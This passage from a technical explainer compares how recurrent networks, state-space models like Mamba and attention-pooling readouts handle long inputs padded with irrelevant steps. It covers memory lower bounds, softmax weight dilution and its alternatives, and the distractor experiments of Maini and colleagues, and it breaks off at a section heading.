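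The Block Recurrent Transformer did better still in the same experiments, reaching 68.85% accuracy, 12 points above the LSTM and 16 above the GRU. It reads the input in chunks and uses attention to update a small set of memory vectors from each chunk. Part of its lead is unrelated to noise, since it also led the LSTM by 8 points and the GRU by 3 on unpadded photographs shown one pixel at a time. The wider gap under noise may come from attention itself, or from reading in chunks, which means information has to be retained over fewer memory updates.

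### States that oscillate instead of fading

A state can hold information without staying constant. If a pendulum has no friction, the size and timing of its swing preserve a record of the push that started it. coRNN applies this idea to a hidden state with a position $y_t$ and a velocity $z_t$. Leaving out constant terms, the update is

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + \Delta\left[\tanh(W y_{t-1} + W' z_{t-1} + V x_t) - \gamma y_{t-1} - \epsilon z_{t-1}\right]$$

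$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \Delta z_t$$

The term $\gamma y_{t-1}$ pulls each unit back towards its resting position like a spring, $\epsilon z_{t-1}$ acts as friction, and the input acts as an external force. Because the step size $\Delta$ is small, each update changes the state only slightly. The derivative of one state with respect to the previous one therefore stays close to the identity, so a product of a thousand such derivatives need not vanish.

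Rusch and Mishra prove that an early step's contribution to coRNN's gradient may be small but does not keep shrinking for earlier steps. The proof requires the weights to stay small relative to the step size, and Rusch and Mishra checked that this held throughout training on their long-memory tasks. They also tested coRNN on the adding problem, in which a network reads a sequence of random numbers, two of them flagged, and must output the sum of those two. coRNN learned to do this on sequences of 5,000 steps, while a plain RNN failed even at 500.

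SpatialRNN produces oscillations in a different way. Its units write to a shared medium and read from it, and the medium's next state depends on its last two, as in a simulation of a wave. In the simplest case, with one coordinate and no new input, the medium follows

$$\psi_t = \mu\,\psi_{t-1} - \alpha\,\psi_{t-2}$$

The solutions behave like $\lambda^t$, where $\lambda^2 - \mu\lambda + \alpha = 0$. If $|\mu| < 2\sqrt{\alpha}$, the two roots are complex numbers of magnitude $\sqrt{\alpha}$. So $\mu$ sets how fast the medium oscillates, and $\alpha$ alone sets how fast the oscillation fades. The oscillation does not fade when $\alpha = 1$, but when $\alpha = 0.98$, only about 0.00006 of its amplitude would remain after 968 steps.

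The design works because the input can change $\mu$ but not $\alpha$. In a plain RNN, the slope of the squashing function multiplies the whole recurrence, so an input that pushes a unit towards its maximum also weakens the unit's memory of earlier inputs.

Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee is incomplete because it treats each step separately. A product of different matrices can grow or shrink even if repeatedly multiplying by any one of them would do neither, so they measured the effect directly in a SpatialRNN trained on images of digits. Over 783 steps, the sensitivity of the later state to the initial one changed by only about 6%.

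They also trained $\alpha$ on a task where the network had to reproduce five symbols after a run of zeros. Accuracy stayed at chance until training had pushed one of the network's four values of $\alpha$ close to 1, then rose quickly. An LSTM's forget gates have the same problem. In their main experiments, the researchers fixed one value of $\alpha$ at 1 from the start.

Neither coRNN nor SpatialRNN has a gate that closes when noise arrives, but the noise in noise-padded CIFAR-10 is easy to filter without one. The benchmark is therefore a fairly easy test of selecting relevant input, although it demands a lot of memory. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the average brightness of a row varies considerably between pictures, whereas the average of 96 independent standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.10. Input weights that respond to smooth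 patterns would therefore let in much of the photograph and little of the noise. The noise also always comes in the same place.

A long memory also makes much less difference on ordinary text. On IMDb film reviews, Rusch and Mishra list the LSTM at 86.8%, and coRNN at 87.4% in its best run and 86.65% on average. The 47-point lead that coRNN had on noise-padded photographs shrinks to less than one point in its best run and disappears on average.

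On EigenWorms the advantage is large again, although few of the steps are distractors. *UnICORNN* reports an accuracy of 86.7% for coRNN and 90.3% for UnICORNN, compared with 69.2% for an LSTM that read 200 randomly chosen steps of each recording. When UnICORNN trained only on the end of each recording, it needed at least the last 10,000 steps to reach 80%. Random steps from the whole recording gave better results than the same number from the end, so the evidence is spread throughout, and a network with a longer memory can use more of it.

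### Writing only the relevant steps

Selection becomes more important when relevant steps are scattered among filler. *Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (2019) tests this with ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, placed at random positions in a sequence of length 100. The remaining positions all hold the same "noise" symbol. After a marker, the network must reproduce the ten symbols in order. All the recurrent networks in the comparison learned the task except EURNN, whose recurrent matrix preserves the length of the state exactly. EURNN probably failed because it has no gate, so it retains the effects of filler as faithfully as those of the symbols.

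Gu and Dao used a very similar task, selective copying, to motivate the state-space model Mamba in 2023. Reduced to a single coordinate, Mamba's update is

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(w x_t + b)$$

Earlier state-space models used the same $g$ at every step. They can solve ordinary copying, where the symbols always occupy the same positions, by learning a fixed delay. No fixed delay works when the symbols are scattered, and a model with constant $g$ writes filler into its state as readily as symbols. Mamba computes $g_t$ from the input. If $g_t = 0$ at every filler step, the filler leaves the state unchanged, and the network processes the ten symbols as if they were adjacent, however much filler separates them. Gu and Dao found that models solved this task with input-dependent updates and failed without them.

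The equation resembles the GRU's, with $1-g_t$ acting as the update gate. A GRU's gate depends on the previous hidden state as well as the current input, so it can admit a word in one context and block it in another. Mamba's gate depends only on the current input to its layer and a few inputs just before it. This restriction lets the model process the whole sequence in parallel during training. Wider context can still influence the gates in later layers, whose inputs already reflect earlier words.

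An input-dependent gate does not guarantee robustness to noise. Mamba has one, and its accuracy still fell to 12.6% when Wang and colleagues replaced the last row of pixels with noise. The gate has to learn which inputs to block, and it isn't trained to block kinds of noise that are missing from the training data.

Skip RNN, which Campos and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a learned switch to either update its state at each step or skip the step by copying the state unchanged. It sets the switch for the next step from its current state, before it uses the next word. It can therefore learn to skip through a passage that is likely to be irrelevant, such as a plot summary, but it can't skip a word because of what that word is. In the IMDb results that Rusch and Mishra list, skipping lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 86.8% to 86.6% and raised a GRU's from 86.2% to 86.6%. On these reviews, skipping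 saves computation but hardly affects accuracy.

### When relevance becomes clear only later

In all of these synthetic tasks, the network can tell whether a step is relevant when it arrives. Sometimes the input marks the relevant steps. In a benchmark from *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021), a second channel is 1 at the five steps to remember and 0 at the rest. The state therefore has to store only the relevant material. The copying task of Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues has five symbols of four bits each, so 20 bits are enough whether ten zeros follow or a thousand. At a length of 1,024, a SpatialRNN with 56 units was right 99% of the time.

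Suppose instead that a network receives 1,000 sensor readings of 8 bits each, followed by a number $k$, and must report the $k$th reading. Until $k$ arrives, it might need any of them, so any two different lists of readings must leave the network in different states. If two lists differed at position 412 but led to the same state, the network would give the same answer for both when $k = 412$ and would be wrong for at least one. There are $2^{8000}$ possible lists, so the state needs at least 8,000 bits. In general, $n$ items of $b$ bits each need at least $nb$ bits.

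The network needs 1,000 bits of memory for 1,000 readings even if each reading is a single bit and the network only has to answer yes or no. If the readings are random bits and the network may be wrong on 10% of questions, it still needs about 53% as many bits.

If $k$ comes at the beginning, the network needs 10 bits to store $k$, 10 to count the readings and 8 to hold the selected reading, for a total of 28 bits instead of 8,000. The two versions have the same readings and answer, and differ only in when the network receives $k$.

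The counting argument gives a minimum, and trained networks may need far more. A state of 250 32-bit numbers nominally holds 8,000 bits. But the smallest SpatialRNN in the copying experiment, with 16 units, carried 32 numbers from step to step, or about 1,000 bits at that precision. It averaged only 69% accuracy on 20 bits of content. Better dynamics can't remove the minimum. Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues point out that although every past step can influence SpatialRNN's state, a state of fixed size and finite precision cannot retain arbitrary information from an indefinitely long history.

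*Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares recurrent networks with attention on a task called sparse averaging. Each position in the input holds a value and a list of $q$ positions, and the network must output, for each position, the average of the values at the positions on its list. Suppose the lists in the second half of the input refer to values in the first half. Halfway through, a recurrent network has not yet read those lists, so its state must hold all the values and has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. An attention layer can do the task with a width that depends on $q$ and grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

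Attention avoids the limit in the counting argument by keeping a separate vector for every earlier position and looking up the relevant ones when a list arrives, rather than by compressing the input better. Each vector can stay small, but total memory still grows in proportion to input length.

### Where ordinary classification falls

Classification with a fixed set of labels is usually the easier case, because the question, such as whether a review is positive, is the same for every input and training can build it into the weights. The network then often needs to keep only a running total of sentiment. Storing a total between −500 and 500 takes about 10 bits, whether the review has 300 words or 3,000.

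However, a fixed set of labels does not guarantee that a small state is enough. A classifier that must detect whether any payment appears twice in a long list of transactions has only two labels, but when a payment arrives, nothing shows whether a duplicate will follow. The network must therefore keep a record of every payment, and a small state will fail on a long enough list.

Many real cases lie in between. A reviewer might write 250 words of praise and then add, "All of this describes the original; the remake is a mess." The last sentence changes the relevance of everything before it, so a single running total would give the wrong label. The network could correct this without storing all 250 words if it learned to discard or reverse the total when such a sentence arrives. The state only has to be large enough to hold the information needed to interpret later text, and for sentiment that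 is usually not much.

The order of reading matters too. The backward half of a BiLSTM reads the sentence about the remake first, so it can use that sentence when it processes the praise. For the same reason, when a system lets its user choose the question, putting the question before the document can make the task much easier for a recurrent network.

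## How does learned attention choose among timesteps?

Attention pooling keeps every hidden state until the network has read the whole input, scores each one, and averages them, giving higher-scoring states more weight. The final state therefore no longer has to hold all the evidence. But the network must learn to score relevant steps above distractors, and with softmax, the usual way of turning scores into weights, the gap between those scores must widen as the input grows.

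The procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each hidden state with a learned vector $q$, the query, to get a score: $e_t = q^\top h_t$.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1: $\alpha_t = e^{e_t} / \sum_j e^{e_j}$.
3. Take the weighted average $s = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.
4. Compute the class scores from $s$, as with any other readout.

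In the earlier toy input, the four states were (0.1, 0.0), (0.9, −0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.0, 0.3), and only the second mattered. With the query (5, 0), the scores are 0.5, 4.5, 1.0 and 0, and the second step gets 94% of the weight. The weighted average is (0.86, −0.18), close to the relevant state, whereas mean pooling gave (0.3, 0.05).

Some networks add a small layer before the comparison. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, compute $u_t = \tanh(W h_t + b)$ and compare $u_t$ with the query, which they liken to the fixed question "what is the informative word".

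Each score depends on a single hidden state. In a one-way network, that state reflects only the text so far, so attention can't lower the score of a word of praise when a later sentence shows that the praise was for another film. In a two-way network, the state also reflects later text, so attention can lower the score, and the same word can score high in one place and low in another. Yang and colleagues used two-way GRUs, and the weight on "good" in Yelp reviews ranged from about 0 to 1 and clustered near 0 in one-star reviews.

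### From translation to a single label

This kind of attention comes from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that translation networks did badly on long sentences because they squeezed each sentence into one fixed-size vector. Their network kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted average before writing each word of the translation. The score of source word $j$ for output word $i$ was

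$$e_{ij} = a(d_{i-1}, h_j)$$

where $d_{i-1}$ is the state of the network that writes the translation and $a$ is a small trained network. What counts as relevant therefore changes from one output word to the next.

Attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8 on English-to-French translation with training sentences of up to 50 words. The network without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more.

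A classifier writes no output sequence, so it has no $d_{i-1}$ to put in the score. A learned query, the same for every input, takes its place, and a single average has to hold all the evidence. (In a variant called max-attention, Maini and colleagues use the max-pooled vector as the query, so that it differs between inputs.)

In an early attempt at this adaptation, Sønderby, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) classified proteins by where in the cell they belong (*Convolutional LSTM Networks for Subcellular Localization of Proteins*). Their attention network classified 85.4% of the test proteins correctly, compared with 87.9% for a last-state readout, a difference of about 30 proteins. The task suited the last-state readout because many of the signals that direct a protein to its location lie near the protein's two ends. The last-state network combined a forward and a backward LSTM, so each end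 was close to one of the final states.

### Unequal weights and a direct gradient path

Attention pooling changes two things at once compared with a last-state readout. It gives the steps unequal weights, and it connects every hidden state directly to the output, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through all the later steps. Differentiating the weighted average gives the direct effect of one state:

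$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_t \left[ I + (h_t - s)\, q^\top \right]$$

The first term comes from the state's direct contribution to the average, and the second from its influence on its own score. Neither contains a product over later steps. Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* that attention mitigates vanishing gradients in a related design, where recurrent states attend to earlier ones.

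Like attention, mean pooling has a direct path to every timestep, and max pooling connects each coordinate directly to the timestep where its value was largest. Comparing attention only with a last-state readout therefore can't show whether the learned weights helped.

Maini and colleagues compared all four readouts on film reviews. With 1,000 training reviews, validation accuracy was 78.4% for mean pooling, 78.0% for max pooling and 77.1% for attention. On test reviews, the last-state BiLSTM did 13 to 14 points worse than the pooled networks. Attention also avoided the last-state BiLSTM's weak gradient in the middle of the review. When the attention network had learned 95% of its training labels, its gradient at the middle word was 3.87 times its gradient at the end. With so little data, the direct path seems to account for the whole gain, because mean pooling achieves it without learning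 how to weight timesteps.

Learned attention weights helped Yang and colleagues, whose collections each had hundreds of thousands of documents or more. With the same encoder, attention scored 49.4% on IMDb reviews with ratings from 1 to 10, compared with 48.2% for max pooling and 47.8% for mean pooling. On five other collections, attention beat mean pooling by 0.6 to 1.2 points. But in *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026), which tests BiLSTMs on top of eight language-model encoders, max pooling beat attention pooling with six of the eight encoders.

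Training also has to find the query. If the query starts at zero, every score is zero and attention pooling is the same as mean pooling. Barnfield and colleagues analysed training from this starting point in a simplified model without recurrence. The first gradient step leaves the query at zero but turns the classifier's weights partly towards the signal. The second step uses those weights to move the query. With enough training examples, the query ends up almost parallel to the signal, but in some settings it points the opposite way, and attention then gives the least weight to the relevant timesteps.

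The factor $\alpha_t$ in the derivative makes such mistakes harder to correct. A relevant step with almost no weight also gets almost no direct gradient, so the correction has to come mainly through the steps that have most of the weight.

### How large must the score gap be?

Suppose each of $k$ relevant steps scores $D$ higher than each of the $n-k$ distractors. The relevant steps then have a total weight of

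$$\frac{k e^D}{k e^D + n - k}$$

For ten relevant steps the totals are:

| Score gap $D$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 69% | 17% | 2% |
| 4.6 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 6.9 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If the $k$ relevant timesteps have the same attention score as the other $n-k$, attention reduces to mean pooling. For the relevant timesteps to receive half the total weight, their score must be higher by $\ln\frac{n-k}{k}$. With $k$ fixed, this gap grows by about 2.3 each time the input becomes ten times longer.

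A classifier can be accurate with less than half the weight on the relevant steps if the noise in the distractors cancels. In the earlier dilution example, with 10 relevant steps among 1,000, mean pooling had an error rate of 38%. Attention with a score gap of 3 puts only 17% of the weight on the relevant steps, but its error rate is 0.2% because the other 83% is spread over 990 noise values that largely cancel. At 10,000 steps, the same gap gives an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 46% for mean pooling.

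Distractors don't cancel when their contributions have the same sign. Suppose the relevant steps contribute $+1$ and each distractor contributes $-0.3$. At a gap of 3, the distractors add $-0.25$ to the average and the relevant steps add only 0.17. The average is therefore negative, and the classifier needs a wider gap to get the label right.

Real scores are also noisy, so some distractors score high by chance. The highest of $n$ independent standard normal scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. Barnfield and colleagues proved that if the signal on each relevant step is somewhat stronger than this and the number of relevant steps is fixed, the error of the best softmax attention classifier goes to zero as inputs grow. At a million steps, $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ is 5.3, while the corresponding scale for mean pooling, $\sqrt{n}$, is 1,000. The theorem assumes the best possible query for each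 length, but a trained network has to use the same query for all lengths.

Splitting the input reduces the gap that any one softmax needs. Yang and colleagues apply attention to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences. Their IMDb reviews average 14 sentences of about 23 words. One relevant word in such a review can get a quarter of the total weight with a gap of 3.1 among the words in its sentence and 2.6 among the sentences. A single softmax over all 326 words would need a gap of 4.7 for the same weight.

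### Why the weights spread out on longer inputs

If scores can't exceed some limit, then neither can the gap, and a long enough input will overwhelm it. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, state this as a lemma. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $\delta$, every weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n} e^{-\delta} \le \alpha_t \le \frac{1}{n} e^{\delta}$$

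Every weight, including the largest, therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Veličković and colleagues prove that the scores always have such limits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers that use softmax attention over the whole input.

In attention pooling over an LSTM, the scores are bounded. Each timestep's score is the dot product of a learned query vector $q$ and the LSTM's hidden state. Every coordinate of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the score's absolute value can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of $q$'s coordinates. Training can enlarge $q$, but after training this limit is fixed, whatever the length of the test input.

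The limits matter at realistic input lengths. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head. The average difference was 5.7, which would give the top token only 7% of the weight even if every other token had the lowest score. The largest difference in any head was 14.8, which could give the top token more than 99%.

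They also trained a small network with one attention head, on sets of up to 16 items, to report a property of the largest item. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. The spreading of attention weights probably explains only part of this drop, because larger sets drawn from the same range also contain more items close to the maximum, which makes the right answer harder to pick out under any rule. Sharpening the weights at test time, by an amount that depended on how spread out they already were, raised accuracy on 1,024 items only to 57.7%.

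### Alternatives to softmax

The alternatives remove the distractors from the formula, set each weight independently, or make the gap grow with length. The table shows the gap that gives ten relevant steps half the weight under several rules. The figures are best compared within a row, because training can scale the scores to suit each rule.

| Rule | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 10{,}000$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
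| Softmax | 4.6 | 6.9 | Weights spread as inputs grow |
| Sparsemax | 0.05 | 0.05 | No direct gradient to steps with zero weight |
| Hard maximum | Any gap | Any gap | Uses one step and can't learn the choice by ordinary gradient descent |
| Softmax over the top 32 scores | 0.8 | 0.8 | Loses any relevant steps outside the top 32 |
| Softmax with scores scaled by $\log n$ | 4.6 | 5.2 | Amplifies scoring mistakes too |

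**Sparsemax**, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) introduced, can give a step a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha_t = \max(0,\; e_t - \tau)$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights sum to 1. In the two-score example, the ten relevant steps share all the weight once the gap reaches $1/k = 0.1$, whether there are a thousand distractors or a million. The drawback is that small changes to the score of an excluded step leave its weight at zero, so training can't easily bring back a relevant step that it excluded by mistake. Sparsemax also excludes any step that scores more than 1 below the top one, and if scores are noisy, the range of scores widens as the input grows. More and more relevant steps can then fall below the threshold.

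Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, found both the benefit and the drawback in small transformers. They used entmax, a family of rules that runs from softmax to sparsemax, at a setting halfway between the two. After training on sequences of 64 tokens, the models had to look up items in sequences 256 times as long. Softmax got 80.2% right and plain entmax only 66.8%, while a version of entmax that learned to scale its scores with length got 99.0%. At 1,024 times the training length, that version still got 95.3%, and softmax got 3.0%.

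**A hard maximum** gives all the weight to the step with the highest score, however small its lead. It ignores the other nine relevant steps, and if a distractor scores highest, it ignores all ten. A small change in a score usually doesn't change which step is chosen, so the choice provides no gradient to learn from. Veličković and colleagues also warn against switching a trained softmax model to a hard maximum, because the wrong item is more likely to have the top score on larger inputs.

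A compromise is to apply softmax only to the $K$ highest scores, which replaces $n$ with $K$ in the formula. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that the weights under this rule do not spread out as inputs grow. But choosing $K$ means guessing how many timesteps will matter. With $K = 32$, the models of Vasylenko and colleagues fell to 6.2% on the lookup task when inputs were only four times the training length.

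**Sigmoid weights** $\sigma(e_t)$ don't have to sum to 1, so adding distractors doesn't reduce a relevant step's weight. But the distractors' contributions still add up, as in a plain sum. To keep their total weight about equal to that of ten relevant steps with weights near 1, each distractor must score −4.6 when there are 990 of them and −6.9 when there are 9,990, the same shift that softmax needs.

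Barnfield and colleagues proved that such weights, computed separately for each step, lose the advantage of softmax in their model and again need a signal that grows as $\sqrt{n}$. Their proof covers any fixed weighting function, but not one that becomes stricter as inputs get longer. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that properly normalized sigmoid attention matches softmax in transformers for language, vision and speech. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) finds a clearer disadvantage for linear attention, which leaves out the exponential. When only one position in the input is relevant, softmax can predict perfectly at every length, while the error of linear attention approaches that of a model that ignores the input.

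Ordinary softmax weights always sum to 1, so when an input contains no evidence, the distractors receive all the weight. Letting the weights sum to less than 1 is useful in this case. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests a version of softmax that adds a learned constant to the denominator, which shrinks the output when no score is high. The constant does not change the ratio between relevant and irrelevant weights.

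**Scaling the scores with length** keeps softmax but multiplies every score by $c \log n$, where $c$ is a constant. The factor $e^D$ in the formula becomes $n^{cD}$, and the total weight on the relevant steps becomes

$$\frac{k\, n^{cD}}{k\, n^{cD} + n - k}$$

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) shows that attention stays focused at any length if the top score leads the next by more than $1/c$, and spreads out if all the scores lie within $1/c$ of each other. Suppose $c$ is set so that the scaling has no effect at 1,000 steps. A gap of 6.9 then keeps 91% of the weight on ten relevant steps at every length. With a gap of 4.6, the relevant steps lose weight as the input gets longer, but scaling slows the loss. At 10,000 steps they keep 31% of the weight, compared with 9% without scaling.

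Nakanishi chose the logarithm after finding that the separate multipliers a transformer learned for each input length closely followed a logarithmic curve. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that logarithmic scaling improved retrieval from long inputs more than multiplying all scores by 1.5. But no single formula suits every set of scores. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the right multiplier depends on how many other scores are close to the highest, which explains why earlier analyses produced laws ranging from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. A multiplier that is too small leaves the top-scoring steps with similar weights, while one that is too large puts nearly all the weight on very few steps, which makes the error worse if one of them is a distractor.

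### Attention without recurrence

Raffel and Ellis (2015), in *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems*, removed the recurrent network. They computed each step's vector from that step's input alone, $h_t = f(x_t)$, and combined the vectors with attention pooling. They tested this model on the adding problem described earlier and on a version whose target is the product of the two flagged numbers.

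On sequences of about 10,000 steps, networks with attention solved the addition task after 3 passes of 100,000 training sequences each, and the multiplication task after 6. Networks with mean pooling needed 17 passes for addition and were still at 80.8% accuracy on multiplication after 100. When a single network had to handle lengths from 50 to 10,000, attention reached 99.9% accuracy on addition and 99.4% on multiplication, while mean pooling reached 77.4% and 55.5%.

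The network achieved this with little of its weight on the flagged steps. Raffel and Ellis passed each score through a tanh, which limits the difference between any two scores to 2. At 10,000 steps, the two flagged numbers could therefore get at most 0.15% of the weight, compared with 0.02% under mean pooling. Most of the filtering must have come from $f$, which receives the flag as input and can make the vector of an unflagged step almost constant. Attention could then strengthen the remaining signal by a factor of up to $e^2 \approx 7.4$. For mean pooling, that would be like shortening the sequence from 10,000 steps to about 1,350. The training times for addition fit this estimate, since mean pooling needed 2 passes at 1,000 steps and 8 at 5,000.

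Addition and multiplication suit this design because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and Raffel and Ellis call the test "somewhat disingenuous" for that reason. If $h_t$ depends only on $x_t$, rearranging the input rearranges the terms of the weighted sum and leaves the total unchanged. On a task where the label depends on which of two symbols comes first, their network could distinguish X, X from Y, Y but not X, Y from Y, X. It would also give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same label. A recurrent encoder avoids this problem because each hidden state reflects the order of the words before it, so attention averages different vectors in the two cases.

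## What happens when distractors are added on purpose?

When researchers surround a text with irrelevant sentences, the accuracy of a BiLSTM that classifies from its last state can fall to chance, and pooling of any kind prevents most of that loss. Learned attention is a few points more accurate than plain averaging in some experiments and no better in others. For spoken digits surrounded by white noise, gates alone keep accuracy high. In all of these experiments, the researchers know which steps are irrelevant because they added them.

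Maini and colleagues ran the most detailed tests on text. The first version of their paper, from May 2020, used four collections: IMDb film reviews, Yelp reviews in five sentiment classes, Yahoo answers in ten topics, and Wikipedia paragraphs labelled by the gender of the person described. The revised version, which they posted that October, adds results for Amazon reviews labelled by product category. The main experiments used only texts of more than 100 words, and the average length in the first version ranged from 143 words for the Wikipedia paragraphs to 240 for the IMDb reviews. Every network was a single-layer BiLSTM, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

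They compared five readouts: last-state, mean pooling, max pooling, attention pooling, and their own max-attention, which uses the max-pooled vector as its query:

$$q^{(j)} = \max_{1 \le t \le n} h_t^{(j)}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{h_t^\top q}}{\sum_i e^{h_i^\top q}}, \qquad s = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \alpha_t h_t$$

The toy example has four states, (0.1, 0.0), (0.9, −0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.0, 0.3), and the query (0.9, 0.3). The relevant second state scores 0.75 and the others score between 0.09 and 0.21, so attention gives the second state 38% of the weight, compared with 25% under mean pooling. The difference is modest because the states have only two coordinates. In a real network, hundreds of coordinates contribute to each score, and the gaps between scores can be much larger.

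Max-attention doesn't learn its query, which should help when training data are scarce. But the encoder then has to produce large values for relevant words and small ones for distractors. A distractor with large values will shape the query and so receive more attention weight.

### Wikipedia text at test time only

In one experiment, Maini and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary IMDb or Yelp reviews and added Wikipedia sentences only at test time. They put the sentences before the review, after it or on both sides, and varied how many they used.

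The last-state network lost far more accuracy when irrelevant text was added on both sides of the review than on one side. With small training sets, it often relied on one end of the input. On IMDb, text added after the review barely affected it, while on Yelp it tolerated text added before the review. Maini and colleagues suggest that one of the two LSTMs dominated, perhaps because clear opinions tend to come early in IMDb reviews and late in Yelp ones. After training on 25,000 IMDb reviews, the network handled extra text at either end, but still not at both.

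Mean pooling lost accuracy no matter where the Wikipedia text was added, because its encoder had not learned to reduce the influence of Wikipedia words. Max pooling and max-attention lost less accuracy. A Wikipedia word changes the max-pooled vector only in coordinates where its value is higher than that of every word in the review.

The results for ordinary attention are less clear. The first version of the paper describes both it and mean pooling as vulnerable, and suggests that a single learned query adapts poorly when the test data change. In a later summary, Maini and colleagues name only the last-state and mean-pooled networks as losing significant accuracy. Training only on film reviews never requires the query to give encyclopaedia prose a low score, so there is little reason to expect it to do so.

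### Wikipedia text in training as well

In a separate experiment, Maini and colleagues added Wikipedia text to the training examples too, so that the networks could learn to ignore it. About 66% of the words in each input came from Wikipedia. An average IMDb review of 240 words therefore became an input of about 700 words, with roughly 240 irrelevant words on each side when the review was in the middle. The revised version gives these accuracies for 10,000 training reviews:

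| Readout | Ordinary reviews | Wikipedia text on both sides | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | 86.6% | 50.3% | 36.3 |
| Mean pooling | 87.1% | 84.1% | 3.0 |
| Max pooling | 87.8% | 86.0% | 1.8 |
| Attention pooling | 89.0% | 86.7% | 2.3 |

Replacing the last-state readout with a plain average recovers 33.8 points of accuracy, and replacing the average with attention recovers another 2.6. Most of that second gain has little to do with distractors, because attention was already 1.9 points ahead of averaging on ordinary reviews. Its lead grew by only 0.7 points when two thirds of the words became irrelevant. Max pooling, which has no learned weights, lost the least accuracy.

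Hara (2026) studied collapse, a failure that can occur when a model averages the vectors in a text (mean pooling), and found that modern text encoders are robust to it because the vectors within each text are concentrated. This finding concerns ordinary texts, not texts with added distractors.

The test reviews in this experiment very probably contained Wikipedia text too, though Maini and colleagues do not say so outright. They used test examples to measure which words mattered to these networks, and their captions mark which positions hold the original text and which hold Wikipedia sentences. If the test reviews used for the accuracy figures had no added text, the table's middle column would instead show how well networks trained on padded reviews classify clean ones.

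### How much does attention add with less data?

The revised version also covers Amazon reviews of fewer than 100 words. With Wikipedia text on both sides, accuracy depended on the number of training examples as follows:

| Training examples | Last state | Mean | Max | Attention | Attention minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 17.4% | 6.6 |
| 2,000 | 6.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 33.2% | 12.4 |
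| 5,000 | 20.3% | 39.0% | 37.1% | 43.9% | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 46.5% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 3.2 |
| 25,000 | 51.5% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 0.6 |

Attention's lead over mean pooling peaks at 2,000 training examples and almost disappears by 25,000. This may be because mean pooling needs an encoder that makes distractor states harmless, which takes a lot of data to learn, whereas attention can get part of the same effect by learning one query.

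Attention's lead does not always shrink this way. On short Yahoo answers given the same treatment, the lead was 2.0 points at 1,000 examples, 4.8 at 10,000 and 2.9 at 25,000.

On the longer Amazon reviews, the last-state network scored 7.8% even with 25,000 examples, while attention reached 59.1% with 2,000 and 69.5% with 5,000. Attention scored only 43.9% on short reviews with 5,000 examples, probably because a long review contains more clues to the product.

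The first version of the paper gives a less favourable picture of attention. These are its IMDb accuracies with Wikipedia text on both sides, and with 1,000 ordinary reviews for comparison:

| Readout | 1,000 ordinary reviews | 1,000 with Wikipedia text | 20,000 with Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | 64.8% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Mean pooling | 73.3% | 68.6% | 86.2% |
| Max pooling | 72.4% | 63.6% | 88.2% |
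| Attention pooling | 67.5% | 67.0% | 85.0% |
| Max-attention | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.5% |

Here ordinary attention scores slightly below averaging at both training-set sizes. With 1,000 examples, scores varied between training runs, by about five points for attention, so the small gaps in that column are weak evidence of a real difference. Max-attention has the clearest advantage, 4.3 points over averaging at 1,000 examples and 2.3 at 20,000.

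Both versions report results for 10,000 reviews with Wikipedia text on both sides. Attention scored 83.2% in the first and 86.7% in the second, while the other three readouts in the revised table changed by 0.3 points or less, so something about the attention network probably changed. The later summary by Maini and colleagues gives a formula for max-attention that scales each hidden state to length 1 before comparing it with the query, a step missing from the first version. If they made the same change to ordinary attention, it could explain the improvement. In that case, whether attention beats a plain average here depends on this scaling step.

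### The same filler can be neutral or misleading

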